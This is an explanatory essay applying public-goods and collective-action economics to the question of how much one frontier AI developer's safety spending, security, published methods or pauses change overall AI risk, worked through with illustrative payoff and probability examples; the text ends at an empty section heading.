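# When One AI Developer's Safety Investment Changes the Collective Outcome

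## The question and the terms it needs

Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each divides its money, staff and computing power between making models more capable and lowering the risk that AI systems cause serious harm. A developer pays for its own safety work, but its rivals and the public also benefit from the lower risk. Economists and political scientists have studied such situations for decades as problems of public goods and collective action, and most of their terms apply to AI.

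Suppose an AI developer with four rivals of similar size could move a tenth of its computing power from capability research to safety research and testing, but its rivals will not promise to do the same. If it does, its next model will probably come out later, and some customers will go elsewhere. Whether the step is worth taking depends on how much it changes the outcome for everyone, and people mean several different things by "changes the outcome".

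### Public goods, free riding and equilibrium

The lower risk is a public good. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Mancur Olson (1965) defined a public good as one that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group if one member has it. A developer cannot limit a smaller chance of AI disaster to its own staff and customers. Olson added that a good is public relative to some group. The lower risk, or shared safety good, is public among the five developers and also among the billions of people who train no models.

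An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that produced it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) use the example of cars with faulty brakes, which endanger pedestrians as well as buyers. They expect companies to underinvest in preventing such harms because the companies do not bear the full cost. Moving the computing power has a positive externality because most of the safety it produces goes to people who contribute nothing toward it.

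Free riding means benefiting from a shared good while leaving others to provide it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the temptation arises when each member's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, members give up more by contributing than they get back from their own contribution, and one member's decision has little effect on what the others do. The last condition is the doubtful one for AI developers.

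Suppose the move costs the developer 4 units of profit and lowers risk by an amount worth 1 unit to each of the five developers and 20 units to everyone else. Each rival faces the same choice.

| Rivals that also move | Developer's payoff if it moves | Developer's payoff if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

A best response is the choice that leaves a player best off given what the others do. In every row here, the best response is to stay put, which is better by 3 units. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing alone. In this game's only Nash equilibrium, nobody moves and all five developers get 0. If all five moved, each would get 1, and the public would be better off by 100. Game theorists call this kind of game a many-player prisoner's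 dilemma.

### The collective action problem as applied to AI

Askell and colleagues, then all at OpenAI, described how AI companies could end up in such a game. Several companies are working on a similar system, and each would rather finish first than second, second than third, and so on. If one cuts its safety testing to go faster, its expected place improves and everyone else's worsens, which gives the others a reason to cut too. Once all have cut, they hold roughly the places they would have held anyway, but their systems are riskier.

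They call this a collective action problem, meaning that all would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it will do better by defecting, given what it expects the others to do. The political theorist Jon Elster's older definition requires that each do better by defecting no matter what the others do. Their weaker definition also covers cases where changing expectations would be enough to change behaviour.

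Askell and colleagues' argument assumes at least a moderate advantage from being first, though they grant that there may be none, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its market. They also assume that companies seek only profit. They do not believe this, but use it to examine a bad case, and they warn that the assumption can become self-fulfilling. Drug companies also gain from speed but do not race to the bottom on safety. The explanation Askell and colleagues find most plausible is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make those firms bear more of the cost of failures. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, still describe a competitive penalty for AI firms that invest heavily in reducing risk. They report that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little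 evidence on how well these work in the long term.

The 2019 paper reduces the decision to one inequality. Let *p* be the probability that a developer gives to its rival cooperating. Cooperating is rational when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

where *a* is the payoff when both cooperate, *b* when the developer cooperates alone, *c* when it defects on a cooperating rival, and *d* when both defect. Five changes therefore favour cooperation: more trust (a higher *p*), a larger gain from cooperating together, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller prize for cheating, and a worse result when everyone cheats.

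If the four rivals in the table move together or not at all, then *a* is 1, *b* is −3, *c* is 4 and *d* is 0. The left side is 4*p* − 3 and the right side is 4*p*, so the developer should not invest at any level of trust. Even if it trusts its rivals completely, it gets 4 by not investing and only 1 by investing.

The result changes if the rivals see the developer move before they choose. Suppose they would never move on their own but would follow the developer with probability *q*. The developer's expected payoff is then 4*q* − 3 if it moves and 0 if it doesn't, so moving is better when *q* is above three-quarters. Askell and colleagues make the same adjustment for games played in sequence, where what matters is how likely cooperation is to follow cooperation and defection to follow defection.

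### Four senses of "making a difference"

Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2014) give two definitions of "efficacy", a central idea in the study of collective action. The first is the probability of making a difference, and the second is whether an action will make a noticeable difference to the collective good. A probability of changing the result is different from a noticeable change, and "making a difference" has at least two other meanings.

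The marginal contribution is the change in the shared outcome that one developer's extra effort causes while the others' efforts stay fixed. In the invented example, it is a reduction in risk worth 25 units in total. Its size depends on the combination rule, meaning whether the separate efforts add up or the weakest or best one determines the outcome.

Some goods are provided either in full or not at all. Suppose a shared testing laboratory opens only if at least three of five developers pay for it. A developer is pivotal if exactly two of its four rivals pay, because its own payment then decides whether the laboratory opens. If fewer or more rivals pay, its payment makes no difference. A developer rarely knows beforehand how many rivals will pay, so it has to consider the chance that it is pivotal. If each rival is independently as likely to pay as not, that chance is three in eight.

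The rivals' response is a separate matter. Other developers may copy the step or ignore it. They may also cut their own safety work because someone else is now doing it, which economists call crowding out, or speed up to take the customers the cautious developer has given up.

Finally, the comparison of benefit with cost depends on whose benefit one counts. The step in the example costs the developer 4 units and returns 1 unit to the developer and 25 to the world. A developer that looks only at its profits should therefore refuse, while an observer who counts everyone should want it to go ahead.

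A step can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the developer moves its computing power without telling anyone, risk falls but no rival can respond. A publicly announced one-month pause might barely change the risk directly, yet matter a great deal if others join it. Even a member who is certain to be pivotal may not contribute. Olson considered a group that gets its good only if every member pledges to pay. Each pledge is then decisive, so each member can hold out for a bribe, and he expected that the group would not get the good at all.

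### Why group size matters

Olson argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group would not organise to pursue a common interest unless something forced or separately rewarded them. Many political scientists at the time assumed that they would. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom records that his argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". That name leaves out his exception for small groups, which may apply to frontier AI.

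In his test for a member acting alone, *V* is the value of the good to the whole group, *C* is its cost, and *F* is the fraction of the value that goes to that member. The member gains from paying the entire cost if *F* > *C*/*V*. Among the five developers, *V* is 5 and *C* is 4, so a developer would need more than four-fifths of the industry's stake in safety to gain from acting alone, and each has only one-fifth.

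Olson sorted groups into three classes on this basis:

- In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough to provide the good alone, so there is a presumption that someone will.
- An intermediate group has no such member, but it is small enough for members to notice whether another is contributing. The good may or may not appear, and it takes some coordination.
- In a latent group, one member's contribution has no significant effect on any other member, so nobody reacts to it. Such a group acts only under selective incentives, meaning penalties or rewards that depend on whether the individual has contributed.

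In an intermediate group, the other members notice when one withdraws because their own burden rises, and they may then withdraw as well. A member who foresees this may keep contributing, though Olson called the result indeterminate.

That reasoning fails in a large group. Olson used a comparison to competitive markets to answer an objection critics might raise, that a sensible person will contribute even there, knowing that if he does not, others will not either. By the same logic, no firm would ever expand its output, since each could foresee that expansion by all would ruin the price. Firms expand anyway because nobody notices one small firm's extra output or changes plans in response. A firm that held back alone would face the same fall in price and have less to sell.

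In the market case, ignoring production costs, a firm has reason to hold back output only if its share of industry sales is at least as large as the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by one per cent. With an elasticity of one quarter, a firm with a quarter of the market should stop expanding. In an industry of a thousand equal firms, the elasticity would have to be a thousandth or less for any firm to have reason to hold back.

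Larger groups are also harder to organise and less likely to contain a small subset of members who gain enough to carry the burden for the rest.

How much group size itself matters is disputed. Russell Hardin, a later theorist of collective action, objected that Olson had conflated two classifications, one by incentives (privileged or latent) and one by numbers (small or large), which often coincide but need not. This summary of Hardin comes from unsigned reading notes on adambrown.info, so the wording may not be his. Olson had already said that noticeability is mostly, though not only, a matter of numbers, and that it depends on what members actually know about each other. A group can publicise who has paid, though he doubted that this had ever done much beyond improving information.

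Unequal groups do better in Olson's account, because a member with a large stake may provide some of the collective good whatever the others do. That member still provides too little, because it stops when its own share of the extra benefit no longer covers the extra cost, well before the point that would be best for the group. Smaller members add nothing, because they already receive more than they would have bought for themselves. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

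### Where frontier developers fit

Few companies develop frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, 12 companies published or updated a frontier safety framework, a document on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. They also note that a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, now underlie applications that reach billions of people.

Developers are also unequal, at least in how much they already do for safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 grades for preparedness against extreme risks. Scores across seven companies ranged from 1.0 (a D) for Anthropic to zero for Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. These grades measure conduct and are weak evidence of who has the most to gain from safety.

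Judged only by how many there are, the developers look like one of Olson's small groups, probably an intermediate one. They would be a privileged group if one of them valued the lower risk at more than the safety investment cost. A company run strictly for profit is unlikely to value it that highly, but as Askell and colleagues point out, companies consist of people who care what their products do to others. A leadership that counted even a modest part of the public's 20 units as its own gain would find the investment worth making.

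Visibility is the weak point, because companies usually don't disclose how they divide their computing power. Bengio and colleagues also report limited insight into how risk management works in practice. Five developers who cannot see one another's safety spending may behave like a much larger group.

### Four kinds of safety investment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides contributions to a public good into giving up resources, as a volunteer soldier does, and constraining one's own conduct, as a factory does when it limits pollution. Spending on AI safety takes four forms, which together include both kinds of contribution.

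Published research is the easiest form of safety investment to share. Rivals can use a new testing method at little cost even if they spend nothing on research themselves, but it lowers the risk from their models only if they adopt it.

Safeguards on a developer's own systems, such as testing before release and filters against misuse, reduce only the risk from those systems. How much they lower the total risk therefore depends on how much of it comes from that developer's models. When thousands of products run on the same model, a fault or a repair in that model affects all of them.

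Security keeps outsiders from attacking, stealing or subverting a model. A thief who wants a capable model can target whichever company has the weakest security, so the value of one company's security depends heavily on how secure the others are.

Restraint, which means slowing, pausing or withholding development, is the kind of safety investment most exposed to competition. Olson's distinction between inclusive and exclusive goods in ordinary markets explains why. A tariff won by lobbying is inclusive, because a firm that does not help takes nothing from those that do. A high price kept up by limiting output is exclusive, because the cooperating firms lose whatever sales a holdout makes, so the arrangement usually needs every firm. Restraint in AI involves both kinds of good. The lower risk is inclusive, since one party's safety does not use up another's. The customers and revenue that a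 cautious developer gives up are exclusive, and they go to its competitors, who may use them to develop faster.

The tenth of computing power in the opening example belongs under two of these headings. The safety work it supports is research or safeguards, and forgoing the capability work it displaces is a mild form of restraint. Rivals might welcome the published results and hurry to fill the gap in the market in the same quarter.

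## How separate safety efforts combine into one outcome

Economists traditionally assumed that the total supply of a public good is the sum of individual contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) argued that two other rules matter in practice. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, the group gets the largest single contribution, as when many people pursue one overwhelmingly important prize and a single success serves everyone.

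Two decades later, Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer systems that depend on the care of many programmers and administrators. He illustrated the rules with a city's defences. If the strength of a wall depends on the builders' combined work, their total effort decides the outcome. If attackers will come over the lowest stretch, the least careful builder decides it. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters. Varian noted that many systems mix these cases. AI safety is also a mixture of them.

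| Combination rule | What the shared outcome depends on | Closest kind of safety investment |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Everyone's effort added together | Research that builds up from many partial results |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | Security against theft, and withholding a dangerous capability |
| Best shot | The largest effort | A published safety method that any developer can adopt |

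The safeguards that developers put on their own models combine by a rule between the sum and the weakest link. Cornes (2007) studied intermediate rules called "weaker link" and "better shot", with Hirshleifer's two rules as the extreme cases.

### Efforts that add up

Suppose each of *N* developers values the total safety effort *G* at 2√*G* and pays 1 for each unit of its own effort, *g*. The square root stands for diminishing returns, since four times the effort gives only twice the value. Each developer's payoff is

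2√*G* − *g*

When total effort is *G*, one more unit is worth 1/√*G* to the developer that makes it and costs that developer 1. Each developer therefore wants the total to reach 1 and no more, whoever does the work, so the equilibrium total is 1 whether there are two developers or twenty.

An extra unit is worth *N*/√*G* to the group, because all *N* developers benefit. The joint optimum is therefore *N*², which is 25 for five developers and 400 for twenty. If five developers share the work equally, each receives a payoff of 1.8 in equilibrium and 5 at the joint optimum. Varian found the same pattern in his model: as the number of identical contributors grows, their equilibrium effort stays constant while the joint optimum rises. Counting the public widens the gap further. If the public's stake equals that of twenty developers, as in the opening example, the optimum for five developers is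 25², or 625.

If one developer publicly commits to an amount of safety effort before the others choose, its rivals still want a total of 1, so they supply whatever is missing. If it commits to half a unit, they supply the other half. If it commits to a full unit, they supply nothing. The total is 1 in both cases, so only the developer's effort beyond the first unit adds to it.

A commitment of 1.5 units would get past this point. The developer would raise its effort by 1.3 units, from 0.2 to 1.5, and safety would rise by 0.5 units. The developer's payoff would fall by about 0.85, while its four rivals' combined payoff would rise by about 2.6. The group would gain overall, but more than half of the extra effort would only replace work that the rivals would have done.

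This result changes when developers are unequal. In Varian's model, the contributor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost provides all the effort and everyone else free rides. Suppose one developer values safety at 3√*G* while the rest still value it at 2√*G*. It wants a total of 2.25 and provides all of it. Its rivals have nothing to cut, so every further unit it provides adds to the total in full. If a rival contributes, the total doesn't rise until that contribution exceeds 2.25, because the first developer cuts its own work to match. Under this rule, the developer that already does the most has the best chance of raising the total by doing more.

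Varian also found that sequential moves never produce more of the good under this rule than simultaneous ones, and sometimes produce less. If the concerned developer can choose first and commit to its choice, it does better by doing nothing. Its rivals then provide 1 unit, which gives it a payoff of 3, whereas providing 2.25 units itself would give it a payoff of 2.25. The total provided falls from 2.25 units to 1. A self-interested developer moving first would do the work only if it valued safety more than twice as highly as its rivals do. A developer that also counts the public's benefit would have much less reason to hold back.

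### When crowding out is partial

The rivals' one-for-one cuts depend on the example's assumption that each developer wants the same total effort however rich it is. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) uses a more general model in which wealth matters. Its key assumption, as stated in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020), is that the total a contributor wants rises with its own wealth plus whatever the others give. When rivals spend more on safety, a developer is in effect richer, so it takes part of the gain as extra safety and cuts its own effort by less than the rivals added.

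How much of the original step remains then depends on how many other developers respond. Suppose each rival cuts its own effort by half a unit for every unit the other developers add in total. With one rival, half of the step remains. With four rivals, only a fifth remains, because each responds to a one-unit step by cutting 0.2 units, half of the others' net increase of 0.4. With nineteen rivals, a twentieth remains. In a large group, these partial responses together nearly cancel the step.

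Bergstrom and his co-authors are best known for showing that a small transfer of wealth among people who already contribute leaves the total contribution unchanged, because those who gain give more and those who lose give less by the same amount. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists the companion result that if a government taxes each giver a fixed sum and spends the money on the good, private giving falls by the full amount of the tax. Five developers that each spend 0.2 units on safety could respond to a tax of 0.2 each by ending their own spending. In the square-root example, a tax of 0.3 each would raise the total to 1.5, because no developer can cut its spending below zero.

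Faias and colleagues show that the neutral result can fail when a transfer involves someone who was giving nothing or makes a contributor stop giving. For example, if money moves from a rival that spends nothing on safety to a developer that does, the developer spends more on safety and the rival has no safety spending to cut, so the total rises. A funder that wants to add to safety research therefore needs to know who is already paying for it.

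Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that in the standard model, where people care only about the total contributed, the share of people who contribute shrinks to zero as the economy grows. Real charities have many donors, so he concluded that a realistic model must include other motives for giving. In later work he added a "warm glow", a private benefit from the act of giving. Someone who gets that benefit does not treat another person's gift as a perfect substitute for their own, so other people's gifts only partly crowd out theirs.

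Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested the prediction on 108 economics students. In groups of three, each student had seven tokens to keep or invest in a common fund. In equilibrium each player would invest three tokens, while six each would have been best for the group. Some groups had to invest at least two tokens per player, which should have made no difference because the equilibrium investment was already higher. Players under this rule invested 0.57 tokens more on average, including the compulsory two. Their voluntary investment was therefore 1.43 tokens lower, which means crowding out was 71.5% of the compulsory amount. It rose to 84% in the last round with each set of partners, when players could no longer influence later play.

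The effect looked much smaller outside the laboratory. Andreoni cites earlier estimates that government grants displaced between 5% and 28% of their value in private donations. These figures apply only loosely to AI companies. Both kinds of study measured responses to money that a government or an experimenter had compelled or supplied, whereas here one developer voluntarily invests more in safety. Companies also don't feel a warm glow, though their staff may. The nearest equivalent for a company is a benefit tied to its own safety record, such as easier recruitment, customers who want a reliable product, or lower liability.

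The effect of such a benefit depends on whether it persists when others do more. *Andreoni-Mcguire Algorithm and the Limits of Warm-Glow Giving* extends the warm-glow model to large groups and finds that crowding out is complete if every member would stop giving once the good reached some high enough level, but zero if a sizeable share would never stop. A developer whose customers demand its own test results is among those who would never stop, because a rival's results cannot replace its own.

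Crowding out is harder to predict when contributors know their own circumstances but not other people's. Barbieri and Malueg found that in this case it can be one-for-one, smaller, or larger. If it is larger, a contribution lowers the total. Developers rarely disclose how much they spend on safety, so theory alone can't rule out any of the three outcomes.

### Security and the weakest link

A thief can pick the easiest target, so overall security depends on the least secure developer. If the payoffs are the same as before but depend on the smallest effort instead of the sum, no developer gains by doing more than the least careful one, because the extra work doesn't change the smallest effort. When all developers make the same effort and it is at most 1, none of them gains by doing less either. Every common level of effort from 0 to 1 is therefore an equilibrium.

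If four developers protect their models at a level of 0.2, a fifth that raises its level to 1 spends 0.8 more without changing the outcome. The increase can still be worthwhile if it leads rivals to raise their levels too. Varian showed that when there are only two developers, and one chooses first and the other can see its choice, they end up at the best of the possible equilibria. A rival that sees the first developer at 1 gains about 1.1 in value by raising its own level from 0.2 to 1, which costs 0.8, so it follows. Under the sum rule, the same rival would respond to a visible increase by cutting its own effort.

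This favourable result weakens when several rivals choose at the same time after the leader has chosen. Each may hold back because it expects another to do so, which wastes the leader's effort. Varian pointed out that a legal standard of care can solve this problem because everyone can then expect the same level of care from the others. Barbieri and Malueg found in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* that even the best weakest-link equilibrium is inefficient if each contributor's costs are known only to itself.

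The least motivated developer also sets a ceiling for the others. If one company would never go beyond 0.3 for its own sake, the others have no reason to either. A larger group of developers is more likely to include such a company. Varian found that when costs vary among contributors, adding contributors raises reliability under the sum rule, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who can do the work at low cost. Under the weakest-link rule, adding contributors lowers reliability, because the contributor with the highest costs determines the result.

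Hirshleifer nevertheless considered the weakest-link rule more favourable to voluntary provision, because each person knows that slacking will lower the outcome for everyone, including themselves. He used this to explain why people often behave unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Laboratory results in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) support the ranking, with free riding least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule.

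Varian showed that identical contributors can reach the joint optimum under the weakest-link rule, however many of them there are, but that optimum counts only the contributors' interests. If five developers protect a public whose stake equals that of twenty more developers, each of the five should provide 25 units of security, but left to themselves they will each provide at most 1. Developers could therefore match one another's security and still leave their models far less secure than the public would want.

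### Independent risks and other developers' carelessness

Safeguards against accidents and misuse work differently from security against a thief who can choose a target. Every developer's models may cause a disaster, and the public escapes only if none of them does. If the risks are independent and developer *i*'s models cause a disaster with probability *pᵢ*, the joint risk is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

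When one developer lowers its own risk by some amount, the joint risk falls by that amount multiplied by the chance that no other developer causes a disaster. This is because a safeguard helps only when no other developer's model would have done the damage anyway.

If five developers each carry a hypothetical 10% risk, the joint risk is 41.0%. If one of them cuts its own risk by 5 percentage points, to 5%, the joint risk falls by about 3.3 points, to 37.7%. With twenty developers at 10% each, the same cut lowers the joint risk only from 87.8% to 87.2%.

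Part of that contrast comes from assuming that each additional developer adds its own 10% risk. Suppose instead that twenty developers shared the original 41.0% equally, so that each had a risk of about 2.6%. If one of them halved its risk, the joint risk would fall to 40.2%. This reduction is still smaller than in the group of five, but mostly because that developer contributed less of the risk.

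Each improvement also makes the next one more valuable. The first of the five developers to halve its risk lowers the joint risk by 3.3 percentage points, and the last lowers it by 4.1. If all five do it, the joint risk falls to 22.6%. A developer that acts early therefore makes its rivals' efforts more effective instead of crowding them out.

Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, examined what this structure does to the motive to invest. Their main example was airline baggage. An airline can screen every bag that its own passengers check in and still lose an aircraft to a bag transferred from a careless partner. Let *p* be a firm's own risk, *L* its loss if disaster strikes, *c* the cost of removing its own risk, and *q* the chance that a careless partner's failure reaches it. If the partner has invested, the firm gains from investing when

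*c* < *pL*

If the partner has not invested, the condition is stricter:

*c* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*

When the partner is careless, the firm gains less from its own precautions. To see the same effect in AI, suppose a disaster would make every developer lose 100 units, whoever causes it, and each careless developer has a 10% chance of causing one. If its rivals are all safe, a developer that removes its own risk reduces its expected loss by 10 units. With four careless rivals, the reduction is 6.6 units, and with nineteen, it is about 1.4.

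When investing costs 8 units, a developer among five will therefore invest if all the others do and refuse if none of them does. Kunreuther and Heal found that identical firms often face two such equilibria, in which either everybody invests or nobody does. In this example, a developer invests if at least two of the other four do, so two early investors could lead the rest to invest.

These calculations fail if the risks are correlated. Suppose all five developers train their models the same way, and the models share a flaw that would cause a disaster in exactly the same circumstances. The joint risk is then 10% instead of 41.0%. Repairing the flaw in one developer's models does not lower the joint risk, because the other four developers' models would still fail. If the developer shares its repair with the others and the repair halves the risk, the joint risk falls to 5%.

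The effect of one developer's safety investment also depends on how unevenly risk is spread among developers. Suppose one developer has a risk of 30% and four others have 2% each, for a joint risk of 35.4%. If the high-risk developer halves its risk, the joint risk falls to 21.6%. If one of the low-risk developers does so, it falls only to 34.8%. A company that is unusually willing to improve its safeguards may already be low-risk, which leaves it little of its own risk to remove.

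### Restraint that any one developer can undo

Some kinds of restraint last only as long as everyone observes them. If several developers have each found a dangerous technique, for example, it stays out of circulation only if all of them stay silent. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem. When several people with the same good intentions can each take an action alone, each takes it if their own imperfect estimate suggests it would do more good than harm. The most optimistic person then decides for everyone, so the group acts more often than it should. The paper compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

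The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will release a harmful model by mistake. Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model would be harmful, and each developer that has one has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one developer releases it is 41.0% with five developers and 87.8% with twenty, by the same arithmetic as for independent accidents. If one developer resolves never to release its model, the chance falls to 34.4% in the group of five, but only to 86.5% in the group of twenty.

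Every developer in the example wants what is best for all, so the problem is not free riding and better incentives would not solve it. Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a principle of conformity, under which each member gives weight to what the group would decide. Members might discuss the decision, vote, or treat others' restraint as evidence against acting. If a developer knows that four competent rivals have kept the same model private, it has some reason to doubt its own favourable estimate.

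This again assumes that the developers' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same faulty test, they will be wrong together, and the fifth can learn very little from its four rivals' silence. The curse also does not apply to every step that a developer takes alone. A company that pauses its own work leaves the others free to continue, so if the pause is a mistake, it mainly harms that company. But if a company publishes a safety method that would also help attackers, nobody else can reverse that decision.

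### Published methods and the best shot

Developers that can choose among published safety methods will use the one that works best, and a slightly worse method adds nothing. This is called the best-shot rule. If a published test already catches 50% of dangerous faults and a developer publishes one that catches 60%, the developer has contributed the additional 10 percentage points. If a rival would have published an equally good test six months later, the developer's contribution is that the better test can be used six months earlier.

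When nobody knows in advance who will succeed, one developer's attempt matters only if all the others fail. If each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of finding a method that solves a problem, the fifth attempt raises the chance of a solution by 8.2 percentage points, to 67%. With twenty developers, the last attempt adds only 0.3 percentage points, because the others will almost certainly have found a solution. A developer can avoid this duplication by working on a problem its rivals have ignored.

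Hirshleifer found that voluntary provision falls furthest short of the optimum under this rule. In Varian's model the outcome is the same as under the sum rule, and one contributor makes all the effort. With the square-root payoffs used above, that developer makes 1 unit of effort and ends up with a payoff of 1, while every other developer gets 2 without making any effort, so each would prefer that someone else contribute.

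A modest early effort can then do harm. Suppose a developer publishes a half-unit method before any rival has started. A rival gets a net payoff of 1 if it makes the full unit of effort, but about 1.4 if it uses the existing method. So it makes no effort of its own, and the group gets half a unit of safety instead of a full one. In this example, any first effort between a quarter of a unit and a full unit has the same effect. The problem disappears if rivals can build on the published work, because their efforts then add to it.

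Publishing a safety method reduces the joint risk more when more rivals adopt it. Suppose a method halves the risk from any developer's models, and the five developers again start at 10% each. If only its inventor uses it, the joint risk falls from 41.0% to 37.7%. It falls to 34.2% if one rival also adopts the method, and to 22.6% if all four do. With twenty developers, the joint risk falls from 87.8% to 87.2% if only the inventor uses the method, and to 64.2% if everyone does. Publication therefore makes the most difference when there are many developers, because each can do little to reduce the joint risk through its own models alone.

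A developer in a hurry may decline to use a safety method that delays each release by a month, even if the method is freely available. Rivals may also adopt the method and drop other precautions, which is another form of crowding out. A developer that wants its research to lower the joint risk has reason to put some effort into making the method easy to apply to other companies' models.

### How long a leader's pause delays the frontier

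The most capable model in existence at any time belongs to whichever developer is furthest ahead, so the pace of the frontier depends on the largest effort, as under the best-shot rule. For a developer considering a pause, that puts a limit on what it can achieve alone. Say the leader would reach some level of capability at time *t*, and the runner-up would reach it *ℓ* months later. If the leader pauses for *T* months and nobody responds, it arrives at *t* + *T*, and the runner-up arrives at *t* + *ℓ*. The world sees that level of capability at the earlier of the two dates, so the delay is

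*D* = min(*T*, *ℓ*)

If the leading developer is three months ahead, a two-month pause delays the frontier by two months, but a six-month pause delays it by only three and leaves the developer three months behind. Repeated pauses do not get around this limit, because each one uses up part of the lead. After a two-month pause, the developer is only one month ahead.

If the runner-up also pauses, the limit becomes the leader's lead over the third developer. In general, *ℓ* is the leader's lead over the most advanced developer that does not pause. A pause by a developer behind the leader does not affect the frontier unless everyone ahead of it also pauses.

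More developers usually means a shorter lead. Suppose *N* developers would each reach a given level at a random time within the same year. The average gap between the first and the second is then 12/(*N* + 1) months, which is two months for five developers and about seventeen days for twenty. Real developers' dates are not random in this way, and an advantage in computing power or staff may keep one company well ahead of many others.

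The formula also depends on the runner-up keeping to its original schedule. If the pause encourages it to speed up, perhaps because it can now win a prize for finishing first, and it arrives *s* months sooner than planned, the limit on the delay falls to *ℓ* − *s*. When *s* is greater than *ℓ*, the pause makes the frontier advance sooner. But if the runner-up has been learning from the leader's published research and products, it slows down when the leader does, and the delay can exceed the original lead.

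A pause can also reduce risk without delaying the frontier. If disaster could come from any of five developers' models, each with an independent 10% risk, the joint risk is 41.0%. A pause by the developer in last place would not slow the frontier, but if it eliminated that developer's own risk, the joint risk would fall to 34.4% while the pause lasted.

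## Thresholds and rising participation

A long pause by the leading developer achieves more if the runner-up joins it, and some safety goods exist only if enough developers take part. One example is the shared testing laboratory mentioned earlier, which opens only if three of the five developers pay for it. Economists call this a discrete public good. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, analysed a game in which each member of a group pays a fixed amount or nothing, and the group gets the good if enough members pay.

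### The chance of being pivotal

Suppose the good requires *k* contributors out of *N* developers, and each rival joins independently with probability *p*. A developer is pivotal if exactly *k* − 1 of its *N* − 1 rivals join, which happens with probability

C(*N* − 1, *k* − 1) · *p*ᵏ⁻¹ · (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

The first term is the number of ways to pick *k* − 1 rivals from *N* − 1. For the laboratory, there are six ways for two of the four rivals to join. If *p* is 0.4, each way has a probability of 0.4² × 0.6², or about 5.8%, so the developer is pivotal with a probability of 35%. If a good requires 51 contributors out of 101 and *p* is still 0.4, the developer's chance of being pivotal is about 1%.

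The chance also depends on how close the expected turnout is to the threshold. In the laboratory example, it peaks at 37.5%, when each rival is 50% likely to pay. It drops to about 5% if each rival is 10% likely to pay, because the laboratory will probably fail anyway, or 90% likely to pay, because the laboratory will probably open anyway.

Some collective goods are produced only if every developer contributes. A pause, for example, might fail if any developer near the frontier carries on. A developer is then pivotal only if all its rivals join. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of joining, the chance that a developer is pivotal is 66% when there are five developers and 14% when there are twenty.

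### When a small chance justifies the cost

Suppose the good is worth 1 unit to each developer and each rival has a 40% chance of joining. For a developer that counts only its own benefit, contributing is worth 0.35 units in the group of five and 0.01 in the group of 101. If it counts everyone's benefit, contributing is worth 1.7 units and 1.0 units, respectively. The chance of being pivotal is 33 times smaller in the larger group, but there are twenty times as many beneficiaries, so the expected value of contributing is only about two-fifths lower.

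A contribution can be worth more in a larger group. If each rival is as likely to join as not, one developer among 101 has an 8% chance of being pivotal, and its contribution has an expected value of 8 units to the group, compared with 1.9 units in a group of five. When expected turnout is at the threshold, the chance of being pivotal is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, while the total stake grows in proportion to the size itself.

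A growing stake does not help when turnout will almost certainly miss the threshold. If a good requires 501 contributors out of 1,001 and each is 40% likely to join, the chance of being pivotal is about three in a hundred billion. The expected benefit of contributing is therefore negligible, even when added up over a thousand beneficiaries.

These figures assume that the developer knows *p*. If it knows nothing about its rivals and treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its chance of being pivotal is 1/*N*, whatever the threshold. This chance is 20% among five developers and about 1% among 101. The expected benefit of contributing is then 1 unit to the group, whatever the group's size, because the larger stake exactly offsets the smaller chance.

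For AI, most of the stake belongs to the public, whose size does not depend on the number of developers. Suppose the laboratory is worth 20 units to the public and 1 to each developer, and each rival is 40% likely to join. With five developers, a contribution is worth 8.6 units to the public and developers combined. With 101 developers, 51 of whom must contribute, it would be worth about 1.3. Adding developers therefore makes each contribution less valuable in this example, although a large enough public stake could still justify it. Whether a company ought to count the public's benefit is a moral question.

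### Equilibrium when several contributors are needed

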